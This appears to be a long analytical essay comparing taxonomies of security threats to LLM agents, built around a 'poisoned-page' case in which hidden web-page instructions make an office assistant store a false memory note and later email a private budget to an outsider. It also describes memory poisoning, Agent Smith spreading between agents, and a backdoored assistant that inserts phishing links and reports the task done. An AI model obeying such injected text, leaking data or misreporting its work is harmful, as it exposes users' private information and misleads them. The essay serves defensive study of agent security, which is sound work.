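Zhang and colleagues give each of their five stages its own layer of protection, and four of the layers could have interrupted the poisoned-page attack. The input layer inspects outside content such as web pages, and can quarantine or rewrite suspicious passages. The memory layer checks a note before the agent saves it. The decision layer compares a planned action with the task the user authorised, which did not include sending the budget to an outsider. The execution layer can block the email or hold it for approval. The initialization layer would not have helped, because it vets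 plugins and settings, which the attack did not involve.

The design accounts for attacks that move between stages. Each layer is built on the assumption that earlier ones may have failed, so a page that passes the input check is still checked later. The layers also share evidence, because a sign too weak to justify blocking anything at one stage may become convincing when combined with a sign from another. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype for OpenClaw to show that this is feasible.

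Some experimental evidence supports putting a defence at a particular point. Lazer and colleagues describe tests by He and colleagues of an agent that runs commands on a computer. More than 75% of malicious commands ran successfully without a sandbox, but the system blocked nearly all of them when it had one. A sandbox works regardless of why the agent issued a command, so an engineer can install one without knowing how the attack began. It would do less to protect the office assistant, which must be able to email people outside the company.

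A threat's location also helps determine who should act. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) distinguishes model creators, who train or develop models, from model consumers, who build products with them. Google's *Risks* lists 15 risks and who can mitigate each.

| Who can mitigate | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model creators only | 4 | Data poisoning, tampering with a model's source code or weights |
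| Model consumers only | 5 | Unintended actions by an agent, unsafe plugins |
| Both | 6 | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data |

A company that builds the office assistant on someone else's model is a model consumer. It is responsible for preventing the assistant's unintended actions, whether they are accidental or caused by an attacker, and can't wait for the model's developer to do it. Google's *Focus on Agents* recommends that agents get the user's approval before they change data or act on the user's behalf, and names model consumers as the ones who can implement this. Responsibility for prompt injection is less clear because model developers and model consumers can both act against it, so each could wait for the other.

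Google assigns responsibility by risk and lists the locations separately. Its *SAIF Risk Map* shows the components where each risk can enter, where people can notice it and where they can mitigate it. These can be three different places, so a security team using the map doesn't have to agree on a single location for a risk before it starts work.

### Classifying the poisoned-page case

The poisoned-page case has a place in each of the 2024 schemes, or rather several places.

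| Event | Cui and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The page's hidden text reaches the assistant | Input (goal hijacking) or toolchain (external tools) | Perception (indirect prompt injection) or action (supply chain) |
| The assistant saves the false note | No suitable category | Memory (long-term) |
| The assistant emails the private file | Output (privacy leakage) or toolchain (external tools) | Action (exchanges between agent and tool) |

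When an application retrieves a web page containing hidden instructions, the threat fits two categories in Cui's scheme, and the reader has to choose between them. Under the input module, the definition of goal hijacking includes instructions hidden in retrieved web pages. Under the toolchain module, the entry on external tools includes attackers who manipulate public data, and warns that information from tools can lead to injection attacks.

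This scheme has no category for the false note. Its "memory and storage" topic covers hardware threats, such as attacks that manipulate a model's parameters through flaws in memory chips, and it uses "poisoning attacks" to mean tampering with training data. The omission is understandable in a survey from January 2024 that was not mainly about agents.

The leak is also hard to classify. Privacy leakage under the language model concerns personal data in the training set, which did not include the budget file. Privacy leakage under output fits better if an email counts as output. However, Cui and colleagues describe the output module as returning the system's answers to the user, and the user here received only a message that the task was done.

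Deng's scheme has fewer gaps, but the reader still has to choose where a threat belongs. Deng and colleagues discuss indirect prompt injection under perception but refer readers to their section on supply chain threats, under action, for more detail. That section describes WIPI, an attack in which a malicious web page alters what an agent reports. Their overview table also lists WIPI under action, but it lists the very similar work by Greshake and colleagues under perception. Their introduction gives indirect prompt injection as an example of the fourth gap, on untrusted external entities, although perception belongs to the first.

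The table also lists different attackers for the two papers, a "malicious user" for WIPI and a "malicious data provider" for Greshake. The second description suits the poisoned-page case better, since whoever hid the instructions never used the assistant. Lazer and colleagues also describe a scheme by Wong and Saade that has layers for perception, reasoning, action and memory. It associates prompt injection with reasoning, presumably because the injected text takes effect there.

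These choices affect which defences an engineer reads about. Someone who files the page under Cui's input module will find classifiers that detect malicious prompts and ways of wording and arranging the prompt, such as enclosing the user's text between two random strings of characters. Under external tools, they will find advice to use only trusted tools, clean the data they return, isolate the software that runs them and give that software as few permissions as possible. Most engineers would want both lists, but an engineer who assumes that each threat has a single correct module may see only one.

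The same is true of Deng's scheme. The defences proposed under perception include marking outside text as data and reminding the agent of the user's original request. The supply chain section recommends stricter audits and trusted tools, and notes that research there is scarce. For the email, the section on exchanges with tools suggests testing an action in a simulation before carrying it out.

The scheme places the false note most precisely, under long-term memory. For that category, Deng and colleagues cite a study in which five poisoned entries in a database of a million were enough for a 90% attack success rate. But their section on long-term memory describes threats without recommending specific defences, and leaves secure memory management to future research. An engineer who classifies the note correctly will have to look for defences under another heading.

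## Threats that cross modules or stages

Difficulties like these led Gan and colleagues to look for another way to sort threats. They argued that privacy leakage spans more than one module and goal hijacking more than one stage, so a scheme based on modules or stages will misclassify both. They gave these two quite different examples instead of defining "cross-module" and "cross-stage". Their argument is easier to judge once the possible meanings of those terms are clear.

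### Five situations

In some attacks, the cause lies in one part of the agent and the effect appears in another. Deng and colleagues describe an email assistant that researchers had built a backdoor into. When a user asks it to write to a friend, it adds a phishing link to the email and then reports that the task is finished. The defect in the model causes harm through the email tool, which sends a message the user may never reread. Cause and effect can also fall in different stages. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attacker who compromises a skill while its supplier is distributing it. The compromise may show up only when an agent executes the skill, and then it looks like a prompt injection.

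A threat can also have several possible entry points. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) extracts 284 distinct attacks on agents from 98 papers, advisories and incident reports. It treats web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs as carriers of the same kind of prompt injection, provided that each exploits the agent's confusion between instructions and data. Among the attacks that take effect as soon as the agent processes the attacker's content, that content entered from an external source in 28, through a tool's output or resources in 18, and through the prompt in 14. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often attackers use each route. The category crosses modules because it groups incidents that began in different places, although any one incident may have a single entry point.

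Corruption can spread from one part to another, and each part it reaches can pass it on. This makes cleanup harder than in the email assistant, where removing the backdoor would be enough because nothing else was compromised. If an agent writes malicious content to a memory it shares with other agents, disconnecting that agent leaves the content in place. Baek and colleagues note that the content can then reach agents that never had any contact with the attacker. The Agent Smith attack spreads even faster. According to Deng and colleagues, an attacker who jailbreaks one agent in a group can infect all the others at an exponential rate.

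Problems can spread even without an attacker. Deng and colleagues cite research suggesting that an agent's step-by-step reasoning may act as an "error amplifier", making a small early mistake grow with every action that depends on it. The office assistant might misread the date of a conference, search for hotels in the wrong week, and then put a useless booking deadline in the calendar.

The corruption may also persist and act in a later session, as it does in the poisoned-page case. Truong-Le and colleagues classify 34 of their attacks as poisoning of memory or of the documents an agent retrieves, and 31 of these take effect only when the agent retrieves the content. In ten attacks, the content entered when the agent wrote to its memory, as the false note did. A delay is therefore normal, but these counts don't measure its length, and an agent can retrieve something minutes after storing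 it. Even a short delay matters for testing, because someone who checks a single exchange between user and agent may see nothing wrong.

Finally, steps that are each permitted can combine into a forbidden result. Suppose that the office assistant may read the company's project files and may email people outside the company. It needs both permissions for ordinary work, but together they let it send a private budget to a stranger. Write $p(a) = 1$ if the rules permit an action $a$ taken by itself, and $P(a_1, \dots, a_n) = 1$ if they permit the whole sequence. The problem arises when

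$$p(a_1) = \dots = p(a_n) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad P(a_1, \dots, a_n) = 0$$

Truong-Le and colleagues describe attacks in which an adversary redirects a legitimate task through substeps that seem valid. A safeguard that computes only $p$ will approve every step. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) discusses one such attack, STAC, which exploits an agent's tools through a long planned sequence. The survey notes that a guard against malicious content in memory would not prevent it.

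These situations can overlap, and the poisoned-page case includes all five. The model's mistake has its effect in the email tool. The same instructions could have arrived in an email instead of a web page. The corruption spreads from the page to the model and then to the memory, where it stays for a week before causing the assistant to take two actions, each within its permissions.

### The argument against sorting by location

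Spelled out, the argument of Gan and colleagues has three premises:

1. Some threats span more than one module or stage.
2. The earlier schemes assign each of these threats to a single module or stage.
3. A single module or stage is an inaccurate location for a threat that spans several.

If all three are true, the earlier schemes misplace such threats.

Gan and colleagues say that privacy leakage comes from "memory issues" in the language model but occurs at the output module, so its cause and effect are in different modules. By memory they mean what a model retains from its training data, not an agent's store of notes. They say goal hijacking can happen both during perception and while an agent interacts with external data, so it has more than one entry point. Threats that depend on spread, persistence or combinations of permitted steps are probably harder to classify by location, but neither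 example depends on these.

The examples show that some threats span several modules or stages. Whether the earlier schemes force each threat into one location depends on what Cui and colleagues and Deng and colleagues wrote.

### How the two schemes treat the examples

Cui and colleagues describe two ways a model can leak personal data. The first is memorisation. If the training data contained "Have a good day!" followed by Alice's email address, a prompt with the same words may lead the model to continue with the address. The second is association, where the model has linked Alice's name with her address and so can correctly complete "The email address of Alice is". Both leaks depend on the prompt as well as the model, and memorised text becomes easier to extract as the matching part of the prompt gets longer.

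Threats that cross modules are a good reason to look beyond the language model, as Cui and colleagues did when they traced a privacy leak to three modules. Their detailed catalogue lists privacy leakage under both the language model and output, the fourth module. Their scheme therefore allows the threat to have more than one location, and it includes more causes than Gan and colleagues describe when they criticise it.

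The catalogue has a different weakness in that its two entries on privacy leakage are not connected, so a reader who finds one has no indication that the other exists. The entry under the language model explains memorisation and association. The one under output mentions complaints to Canada's privacy commissioner about OpenAI's handling of personal information, and employees who disclose business secrets by using chatbots at work. Those secrets leave the company in the prompt, before the system produces any output, so "output" seems the wrong label for that example.

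Goal hijacking is a weaker counterexample to Deng and colleagues' scheme than it first appears. They say that a prompt can contain the developer's instructions, the user's input and "external context", which includes material that the agent retrieves, and they assign all of this to perception. Text from an external database therefore passes through the same stage as typed text when it enters the prompt. Gan and colleagues reason in much the same way about their own classification, in which both routes count as inputs to the model.

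But Deng and colleagues don't apply this consistently, since they connect indirect prompt injection with three different parts of their scheme, as the poisoned-page case showed. Their overview table doesn't limit a paper to one location either. Besides Morris II, which has three rows, at least five works appear twice:

| Work | Locations in the table |
|---|---|
| Agent Smith | Perception; other agents |
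| Geiping and colleagues | Perception; environment |
| Pan and colleagues | Environment; other agents |
| Liang and colleagues | Environment; other agents |
| ToolEmu (also listed as Ruan and colleagues) | Brain; action |

A paper listed in two rows may describe two separate threats rather than one threat with two locations. For example, Deng and colleagues cite Geiping's paper both for extracting an agent's instructions and for exhausting its computing resources. Agent Smith is better evidence of a threat that crosses modules, because it is a single attack that enters through what one agent perceives and spreads through communication with others. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* uses different classes, but it also places Agent Smith in two of them and calls it a hybrid.

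Gan and colleagues' complaint is more justified for the study of indirect prompt injection by Greshake and colleagues. Deng's table lists the study only once, under perception, although the effects given there include data theft, self-spreading attacks and contaminated data. Baek and colleagues, who reviewed the same study, add persistent compromise and unauthorised actions. A reader looking in Deng's table for attacks on memory or tool use would miss the study.

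### When a single location is accurate

Whether the remaining premise holds, that one location is inaccurate for a threat that spans several, depends on what the location is supposed to mean. "Input" accurately describes where an attack entered, even if the attack did its damage elsewhere. It becomes inaccurate if a reader takes it to mean that the whole attack happened there, or that input is the only place to stop it.

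A scheme can avoid that misunderstanding by stating its rule for classifying threats. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* organises threats by their primary phase of origin and states that many span several phases. Truong-Le and colleagues also give each attack exactly one class, but they choose it by the decisive mechanism. An attack counts as memory poisoning only if it could not have worked without the poisoned memory. By this rule the poisoned-page case is memory poisoning, because the leak a week later would not have happened without the note. If the same page had made the assistant send the budget file immediately, the attack would be a prompt injection. Both labels classify the attack correctly, though they leave out most of its path.

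A taxonomy that recorded only the boundary where a threat arises, and not its path, would treat some different threats as alike. Baek and colleagues show this with two studies of groups of agents, AiTM and MAMA. In both, the trouble arises in communication between agents, but the AiTM attack redirects what the agents do, while MAMA measures how much private information an attacker can extract from them. A company would worry about the two for different reasons and need different tests. Threats that involve the same part of an agent can also have different sources. AiTM and AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, both involve an agent's reasoning, but the malicious instructions come from another agent's messages in AiTM and from tool outputs in AgentDojo.

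One way to classify a threat that crosses modules or stages is to record both the channel through which it enters and the stage where it takes effect. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) analyse these separately in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. They found that most attacks target the stages in which an agent reasons and selects an action. Attackers cannot access those stages directly and have to reach them through channels such as user requests or tool responses, so knowing which stage an attack targets is not enough to identify how it entered.

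The criticism of the 2024 schemes is therefore partly right. Threats do span modules and stages, but neither scheme confines every such threat to a single location, and a single location is not always a mistake. The main fault in both schemes is that they state no rule for choosing a location, so readers can't tell whether it marks the threat's cause, entry point or effect. They also don't reliably link the entries for a threat listed in several places. Better definitions and cross-references would fix these problems for many threats, without a new taxonomy.

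### The same flaw from different viewpoints

Better definitions will not settle every case, and this difficulty is much older than AI agents. Bishop and Bailey demonstrated it with a flaw in xterm, a terminal window program for Unix. On some systems xterm ran with the administrator's privileges, which let it write to any file. It could also log the user's session to a file the user named. To prevent abuse, xterm first checked whether the user had permission to write to that file, and then opened it.

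Xterm checked the file and then opened it, with a brief gap between the two steps. An attacker could name a harmless file, wait for xterm to approve it, and then replace it with a link to the system's password file. Xterm would then open the password file under the approved name and write to it with the administrator's privileges.

Bishop and Bailey tried to classify this flaw with categories from Protection Analysis, a 1970s research project. The flaw involved three processes, and its category depended on which process's viewpoint they took. The category changed again when they described the operating system at a higher level of abstraction, where a directory is a single object, replacing a file counts as writing to it, and opening a file counts as reading it.

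| Viewpoint | What went wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| xterm | The name referred to a different file by the time xterm used it | Improper change |
| The attacker's process | It could remove the connection between the name and the original file | Improper deletion |
| The operating system | Checking and opening should have been one indivisible step | Improper indivisibility |
| The operating system, at a higher level of abstraction | One process wrote to the directory while another was using it | Improper sequencing |

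All four classes are correct, and more evidence about what happened would not narrow them to one. A taxonomy gives a unique answer only if it specifies the viewpoint and the level of abstraction as well as the categories.

The people responsible for the model, the memory and the email tool also each see the poisoned-page case differently. At a higher level of abstraction, the company's data protection officer might treat the whole assistant as one object and see only that a private file went to the wrong person.

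Whether a threat crosses modules depends on how the agent is divided. Gan and colleagues put memory and tools in a single group, "external entities", while Baek and colleagues separate memory and knowledge from action and tools. If a tool copies a malicious document directly into an agent's memory, the attack crosses modules only in Baek and colleagues' division.

The division into stages is just as flexible. Shahriar and colleagues divide an agent's loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. In the simpler division into perceiving, planning and acting, the assistant is perceiving when it reads the user's request, retrieves the note and reads the web page. The longer list would put these under perception, retrieval and observation respectively. Goal hijacking through a typed request and goal hijacking through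 a web page would therefore enter at the same stage in the simpler division but at different stages in the longer one.

A classification with fewer, broader stages would have fewer cross-stage threats. With only one stage, it would have none, but an engineer would learn nothing from it. Dividing the agent into more stages locates threats more precisely but also creates more boundaries for them to cross.

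### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build reliable computer systems have a vocabulary for causes and effects that move between components. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out its main terms. (Landwehr, who led the earlier study of 50 security flaws, was one of the authors.)

A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong value in a database. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. It can be inside or outside the system, and it is dormant until it produces an error. An external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets the external one in. They call a malicious external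 fault an attack.

These terms apply to each component as well as to the whole system. Suppose that component B relies on component A. A fault in A produces an error, which may turn into further errors as A continues to work. If an error reaches the point where A delivers its service to B, then A has failed. For B, this failure is an external fault, and it can produce an error in B. The result is a chain:

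$$\dots \rightarrow \text{fault} \rightarrow \text{error} \rightarrow \text{failure} \rightarrow \text{fault} \rightarrow \text{error} \rightarrow \text{failure} \rightarrow \dots$$

Applied to the poisoned-page case, the chain runs through four links:

| Component | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, session 1 | Instructions hidden in the web page | A plan to save a false note | The model asks to store a preference that the user does not have |
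| Memory | The model's request | The false note, which nobody notices for a week | The memory returns the note as a real preference |
| Model, session 2 | The false preference in the prompt | A plan with an extra email | The model asks to send the budget file to an outsider |
| Email tool | The model's request | A message with the wrong recipient | The private file leaves the company |

The vulnerability in session 1 is that the model cannot separate the user's instructions from a stranger's text. This vulnerability may have existed since training, long before anyone wrote the hotel page.

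Two investigators can name different causes for the same incident and both be right. For the memory software, the false note is an error caused by the model's bad request. For the model in session 2, the note is a fault that causes a bad plan. If one investigator classifies the incident as memory poisoning and another calls it an unauthorised tool call, they have picked different events in the same causal chain. They could settle their disagreement by saying which component they mean and whether they are naming its fault, error or failure.

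An error does not always cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system may never use the part of its state that contains the error, or may overwrite that part first. The user might delete the false note, or never ask for anything that leads the assistant to retrieve it. The case would still appear in a count of poisoned memories but not in a count of leaks.

They also describe *elusive* faults, which are hard to reproduce because they become active only under particular combinations of internal state and external requests. For example, if an investigator repeats the request from session 2 on a fresh copy of the assistant, the copy will write to the team and send nothing to the outsider, because it doesn't have the false note. The assistant would appear to work correctly unless the investigator had also preserved its original memory.

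The chain has no natural starting point. Someone wrote the hidden instructions, and the model's vulnerability resulted from decisions its developers made. Avižienis and colleagues treat each component as a system with its own components, until the internal structure can't be discerned or is no longer of interest. Their phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" reflects the fact that somebody has to decide where to stop looking. A company that can't retrain the model might reasonably take the model's vulnerability as a given and look for the cause in its own software, while the model's developer would do the opposite.

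It is also debatable whether every component in the table failed. The email tool sent the requested message to the given address. If its specification says only that it must deliver messages from the assistant, it worked correctly. The same might be true of the memory software, which returned exactly what the model had stored. Avižienis and colleagues allow for a service that complies with its specification but is still unacceptable to its users. In that case, the fault is in the specification and may be an omission.

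Permitted steps can combine into a forbidden result even when no one attacks the agent. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to update an outside contractor on a project. The assistant reads the project files, which include a private budget, and attaches the budget to its email. An engineer who inspected each module separately could find them all working as specified. The system lacks a rule about what the assistant may do with a private file after reading it, and neither the file reader nor the email tool could enforce that rule without a record of what the other had done.

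## Source and impact as separate questions

When an assistant attaches a private budget to an honest project update, the impact is the same as in the poisoned-page case, but the source is different because there is no attacker. Gan and colleagues proposed classifying threats by both source and impact. Their proposal depends on what the two words mean, and writers on agents use each in several senses.

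### Why one list is not enough

Suppose a security team files each incident under one heading, from a list that includes "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access". Prompt injection describes where a threat comes from, namely text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Unauthorised access describes what a threat leads to. The poisoned-page case belongs under both headings, and better definitions won't change this, because the headings answer different questions. (An "unauthorised tool call" answers yet another, since it names the wrong behaviour that links a source to an impact, and some later schemes give it an axis of its own.)

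The list also produces misleading counts. If the team files six incidents as prompt injection and four as unauthorised access, there could have been anywhere from six to ten prompt injections and from four to ten unauthorised accesses. The team can't tell how many prompt injections led to unauthorised access, which is probably what the company most wants to know. If the team recorded source and impact in separate columns, it could count those incidents.

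Even a small grid for the office assistant shows how freely sources and impacts combine:

| Where the trouble began | Private information gets out | Records become wrong | A service stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page | Hidden text makes the assistant email the budget to a stranger | The page gives an old booking deadline, which the assistant puts in the calendar | Hidden text sends the assistant into an endless series of searches |
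| The user's request | The user names the wrong recipient | The user confuses two meetings and has the assistant move the wrong one | The user sets a task so large that it uses up the company's monthly allowance |
| The assistant's own mistake | The assistant invents a colleague's address and sends a file there | The assistant makes up a deadline | The assistant installs an update that breaks another program |

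Each row has one source and three impacts, and each column has one impact and three sources.

Risk assessors have long known that source and impact are separate questions. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which covers US federal information systems, describes many-to-many relationships between the sources of threats, the events they cause and the impacts of those events. In its example, a server could go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure.

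The guide also describes assessments that start from sources and others that start from impacts. It warns that the starting point can lead people to overlook some risks, and suggests adding a second one. For example, a team that started by listing the office assistant's possible attackers would miss the honest project update, which it would probably find if it also started from the impact "the budget gets out".

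A classification that separates sources from impacts can still mix them. *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) discusses the sources of threats in one part and the impacts in another, but its sources include both prompt injection and "data extraction attack", a name for what the attacker obtains. This mistake is easy to make because security specialists have named some attacks after the method and others after the result, depending on which seemed more distinctive.

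### What counts as a source

The source of the poisoned-page incident could be the stranger who hid the instructions, the web page, or the model's inability to tell a stranger's text from its user's wishes.

| Meaning of "source" | Question | Answer in the poisoned-page case | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what set the threat in motion? | The stranger who hid the instructions | Report the website or block it |
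| Entry point | Through which channel did the harmful content first reach the agent? | The web page that the assistant opened | Screen pages before the model reads them |
| Underlying flaw | Which weakness allowed it to work? | The model can treat a stranger's text as an instruction | Train the model to rank instructions by trust |

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The stranger could have sent an email instead, or someone else could have exploited the same flaw through the same website. There might also be no attacker. If a hotel's page for its own staff contains the instruction "forward all invoices to the accounts office", an assistant might obey it. Engineers who know only that the source was a web page can decide where to put a filter, but they can't tell whether anyone meant harm.

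NIST defines a threat source as either an intent and method aimed at exploiting a vulnerability, or a situation and method that may exploit one by accident. It distinguishes hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment or software that the organisation controls, and disasters or failures beyond its control. This sense of "source" is closest to the actor, though it includes things that may not count as actors, such as a failing disk. An entry point would presumably be part of the method. NIST would normally call the underlying flaw a vulnerability, not a source. Deng and colleagues' "risk source" column instead gives a location in the agent's workflow.

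### Origins in two schemes from 2026

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) classifies each risk by where harmfulness first emerges. It uses these categories to train a guard, a model that watches an agent and blocks unsafe actions. In user-originated risks, the user has a harmful aim, which may look like ordinary business. In environment-originated risks, an unsafe objective appears in outside material such as an email, a file or a tool's output. In agent-originated risks, the agent plans badly, acts on a wrong assumption or does more than the user asked, even if nobody intends harm.

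These categories suit the task because a risk's origin determines how to build a training example. For an environment-originated risk, the system that generates examples has to decide how to plant harmful content, and a simulator then puts it into a tool's output. The other two kinds of risk don't need planted content. Xiong and colleagues produced 75,180 labelled examples. The resulting guard did well in tests, but they reported its results by benchmark and not by origin, so the results provide little evidence about whether the three categories are the right ones.

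The poisoned-page case clearly originates in the environment, but below the top level the scheme mixes sources with impacts. Of the environment category's six subcategories, the case fits prompt injection, goal hijack, tool-use steering, data exfiltration and memory poisoning, but not resource exhaustion.

Xiong and colleagues group user-originated risks by type of harm, such as fraud or violence. NIST noted that some taxonomies classify threat sources by impact. That makes sense here because all these risks come from the user, so origin can't distinguish them. But a reader looking for every case of fraud won't find those that began with a malicious email under the same heading.

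*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also classifies threats to agents by source, but its categories are different: endogenous threats, which stem from flaws within the agent; exogenous threats, which come from outside adversaries; and interaction threats, which arise from feedback between the agent and its surroundings, including tools and other agents.

These definitions use "source" in different senses. "Endogenous" refers to a flaw, "exogenous" to an actor, and "interaction" to a process. Since an attacker typically exploits a flaw while the agent is interacting with something, one attack can belong to all three categories.

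Xu and colleagues place some attacks in more than one category in their survey. In one study they cover, researchers showed adversarial pop-up windows to agents that operate computers by looking at the screen, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time on average. Xu and colleagues cite it as a failure of perception (endogenous), as an adversarial example (exogenous) and as abnormal perception of the environment (interaction). They cite AgentPoison, which plants malicious entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base, as both endogenous and exogenous.

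The survey partly solves the problem with a separate layer of six underlying architectural weaknesses, which it matches to 17 families of threats. One weakness is "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep instructions apart from data. Each family has one main weakness and up to two others that make it worse. The pop-up attack appears in three families, so classifying it by source gives three answers. Classifying it by weakness gives one, because all three families have the same main weakness, which is that agents don't verify what they observe.

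An attack doesn't always match a single weakness. AgentPoison belongs to two families with different main weaknesses. The poisoned-page case involves at least three of the six, because the model confuses data with instructions, the memory stores an unchecked note, and the email tool lets a mistaken plan have real consequences.

The top level of JANUS is easier to apply because harmfulness usually first emerges in a single place. The list of weaknesses is more useful to someone designing an agent, who can't choose the attackers but can change how its memory works.

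### What counts as an impact

NIST defines the level of impact as the magnitude of harm expected when someone discloses, changes or destroys information without authorization, or when information or a system becomes unavailable. This definition connects the violation of a security property with the harm that follows from it. Other writers use "impact" for either one.

The properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability. An older scheme sorted attacks by three results that match them. Leakage violates confidentiality, corruption violates integrity and denial violates availability. In the poisoned-page case, the false note violates integrity and the leaked budget violates confidentiality. The harm might be a contract that the company loses because a competitor has seen its figures.

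*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) classifies impacts by the security property they violate. It reviews 198 works and lists 52 threats to systems that use language models, giving each threat one label for its main type of damage. The label is integrity for 28 threats, confidentiality for 17 and availability for 7. The attacker's strategy is in a separate column, which is useful because one strategy can have many results. For example, an attacker can use indirect prompts to break a model's restrictions, disrupt a service or steal a user's data.

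The integrity category is so large partly because Moia and colleagues count misuse as a violation of integrity, whereas NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems gives misuse its own category. Twenty of their 28 integrity threats involve jailbreaking a model or otherwise manipulating its behaviour. They concede that a jailbreak may leave the model's files unchanged, but argue that it makes the model behave differently from how its developers programmed it. This stretches the word "integrity" a good deal, because when a user persuades a chatbot to write a phishing email, no record has changed and the person harmed is the recipient.

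He et al. classify impacts by who or what is harmed: humans, the environment or other agents. They count both the physical world and computer networks as part of the environment. In one of their examples, an attacker interferes with the training of an agent that manages a home's energy use. The agent then leaves appliances running all day, which raises the household's bills and carbon emissions.

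A violation need not cause harm. Suppose the assistant emails the budget to an outsider who stopped using that address years ago and never opens the message. Nobody is worse off, but the assistant has still violated confidentiality, and the company should still fix the problem.

Harm can also occur without a violation. He and colleagues describe a shop assistant agent, Eva, serving a customer who wants an unsweetened drink such as plain soda water. Eva misunderstands "sugar-free" and recommends sugar-free cola, which contains artificial sweeteners that could sicken a customer who is sensitive to them. Eva has revealed no secrets and altered no records, and the shop's systems are working normally.

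Investigators can often identify a violated property from logs soon after the event, whereas harm may take months to appear and may happen where the company can't see it. But if a record contains only violated properties, a leaked lunch menu gets the same label as a leaked medical file.

### Attacks and accidents

People generally use "security" for protection against adversaries and "safety" for preventing harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Whether an adversary is involved does not determine a risk's entry point or its impact. For example, a web page can mislead an agent because someone planted instructions in it or because it is out of date.

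Xiong and colleagues give an example without an adversary. An agent has set up a computer to calculate lighting for 3D graphics. It later plans to install a newer graphics driver so that the same computer can train a model, but the new driver would break the lighting software. The impact would be the same if an attacker had tricked the agent into installing the driver.

Schemes that classify risks by origin often build intention into their categories, so the categories reveal more about intention, and less about the channel, than their names suggest. In JANUS, user-originated risk covers only harmful aims, so if a user gives vague instructions in good faith and the agent does something unsafe, the risk is agent-originated. An honest web page with an old booking deadline does not clearly belong under "environment" either, because it contains no unsafe objective. Xiong and colleagues would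 probably call the result an incorrect assumption by the agent.

Intention should have its own column, partly because it affects how to estimate likelihood. NIST recommends considering an adversary's intent, capability and choice of target for attacks, and historical evidence and other data for accidents. Adversaries also react to defences by changing their timing, targets or methods, which NIST calls threat shifting, so past incidents are a better guide to future accidents than to future attacks. For example, if a company starts to screen web pages, attackers may switch to email, while legitimate pages will go out of date at the same rate as before.

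### Cases that test the distinction

An impact can become the source of the next event, much as one component's failure becomes the next one's fault in the chain that Avižienis and colleagues describe. In another of He and colleagues' examples, attackers poison the knowledge of a museum guide agent. The guide passes false claims about palaeontology to a teaching agent, which repeats them to students. The false claims are an impact of the attack on the guide and the source of the teaching agent's errors.

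Anyone who labels an incident therefore has to say which event they mean. In the poisoned-page case, taking "source" to mean the entry point and "impact" to mean the violated property, there are at least three correct answers:

| Event | Source | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves a note | Web page | Integrity |
| The assistant emails the budget | False note in memory | Confidentiality |
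| The whole incident | Web page | Integrity and confidentiality |

The description of the whole incident is short, but it leaves out the memory, where the company could have stopped the attack. NIST's guide allows for this with *threat scenarios*, which are chronological sets of events that assessors attribute to one or more sources.

When a user makes a harmful request, the source of the risk is the person the agent is supposed to serve. For example, a user might ask the office assistant to find a colleague's home address in the company directory and write a threatening letter. The user is the actor and the request is the entry point. If the user is allowed to read the directory, the colleague suffers harm even though the assistant might not violate confidentiality, integrity or availability.

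A classification based only on violated properties would either miss this case or count it as an integrity violation, as Moia and colleagues do with jailbreaks. NIST's definitions handle it better because they include impacts on individuals and threats directed through one organisation against another. In JANUS, the case is clearly user-originated. Xu and colleagues put jailbreaks under exogenous threats, which makes the user an outside adversary. But if the assistant wrote the letter without resistance, the problem would seem to be endogenous, a defect in the assistant's values. The category of the same request could therefore depend on how hard the user had to try.

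Some defects matter only when an attacker uses them. The sources of threats listed by He and colleagues include "technical vulnerabilities", such as hallucination. They explain that these defects arise without malice but create openings for attackers. Hallucination belongs on the list because it can cause harm by itself. A backdoor is harder to classify as a source because it does nothing until something triggers it. Xu and colleagues describe an attack on agents with physical bodies in which a road sign activates hidden behaviour. The actor who created the backdoor may not be the person who puts up the sign.

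One way to identify an incident's source is to imagine the incident without the attacker. The user would still lose a hotel room because of the hallucinated deadline. The backdoor would probably stay dormant, though a road crew could trigger it by accident. If a model confuses data with instructions, the outcome depends on what it reads. The page would be harmless if nobody had poisoned it, but the model could still mistake the hotel's honest note to its staff for an instruction and send an invoice to the wrong place.

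The same defect can therefore be the source of one incident and only a vulnerability in another. If investigators record the actor, the entry point and the flaw separately, they can write "none" under actor for the hotel's note and don't have to decide whether the entry point or the flaw was the source.

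## The source-and-impact table of 2024

Gan and colleagues use a single column for the source of a threat, which shows whether it came from what the model read, from the model itself, or from both. This is simpler than separating the actor, the entry point and the flaw, which takes three columns. A second column gives the impact, so the table combines two questions that He and colleagues had treated separately earlier in 2024.

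### Three sources and three impacts

The sources are defined by what an attacker can do. With *problematic inputs*, attackers can't modify the model but can design inputs that cause malicious outputs or behaviour. With *model flaws*, the inputs are always benign, and the risk comes from the model's own defects. With *combined threats*, attackers design inputs to exploit the model's vulnerabilities.

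A threat has an impact on *security or safety* if the model produces incorrect output, which includes factual errors and output that doesn't match what developers or users need. The impact is on *privacy* if private information leaks, and on *ethics* if the output is not "incorrect" but raises concerns such as unfairness.

Gan and colleagues sort ten threats this way.

| Threat | Source | What happens | Impact |
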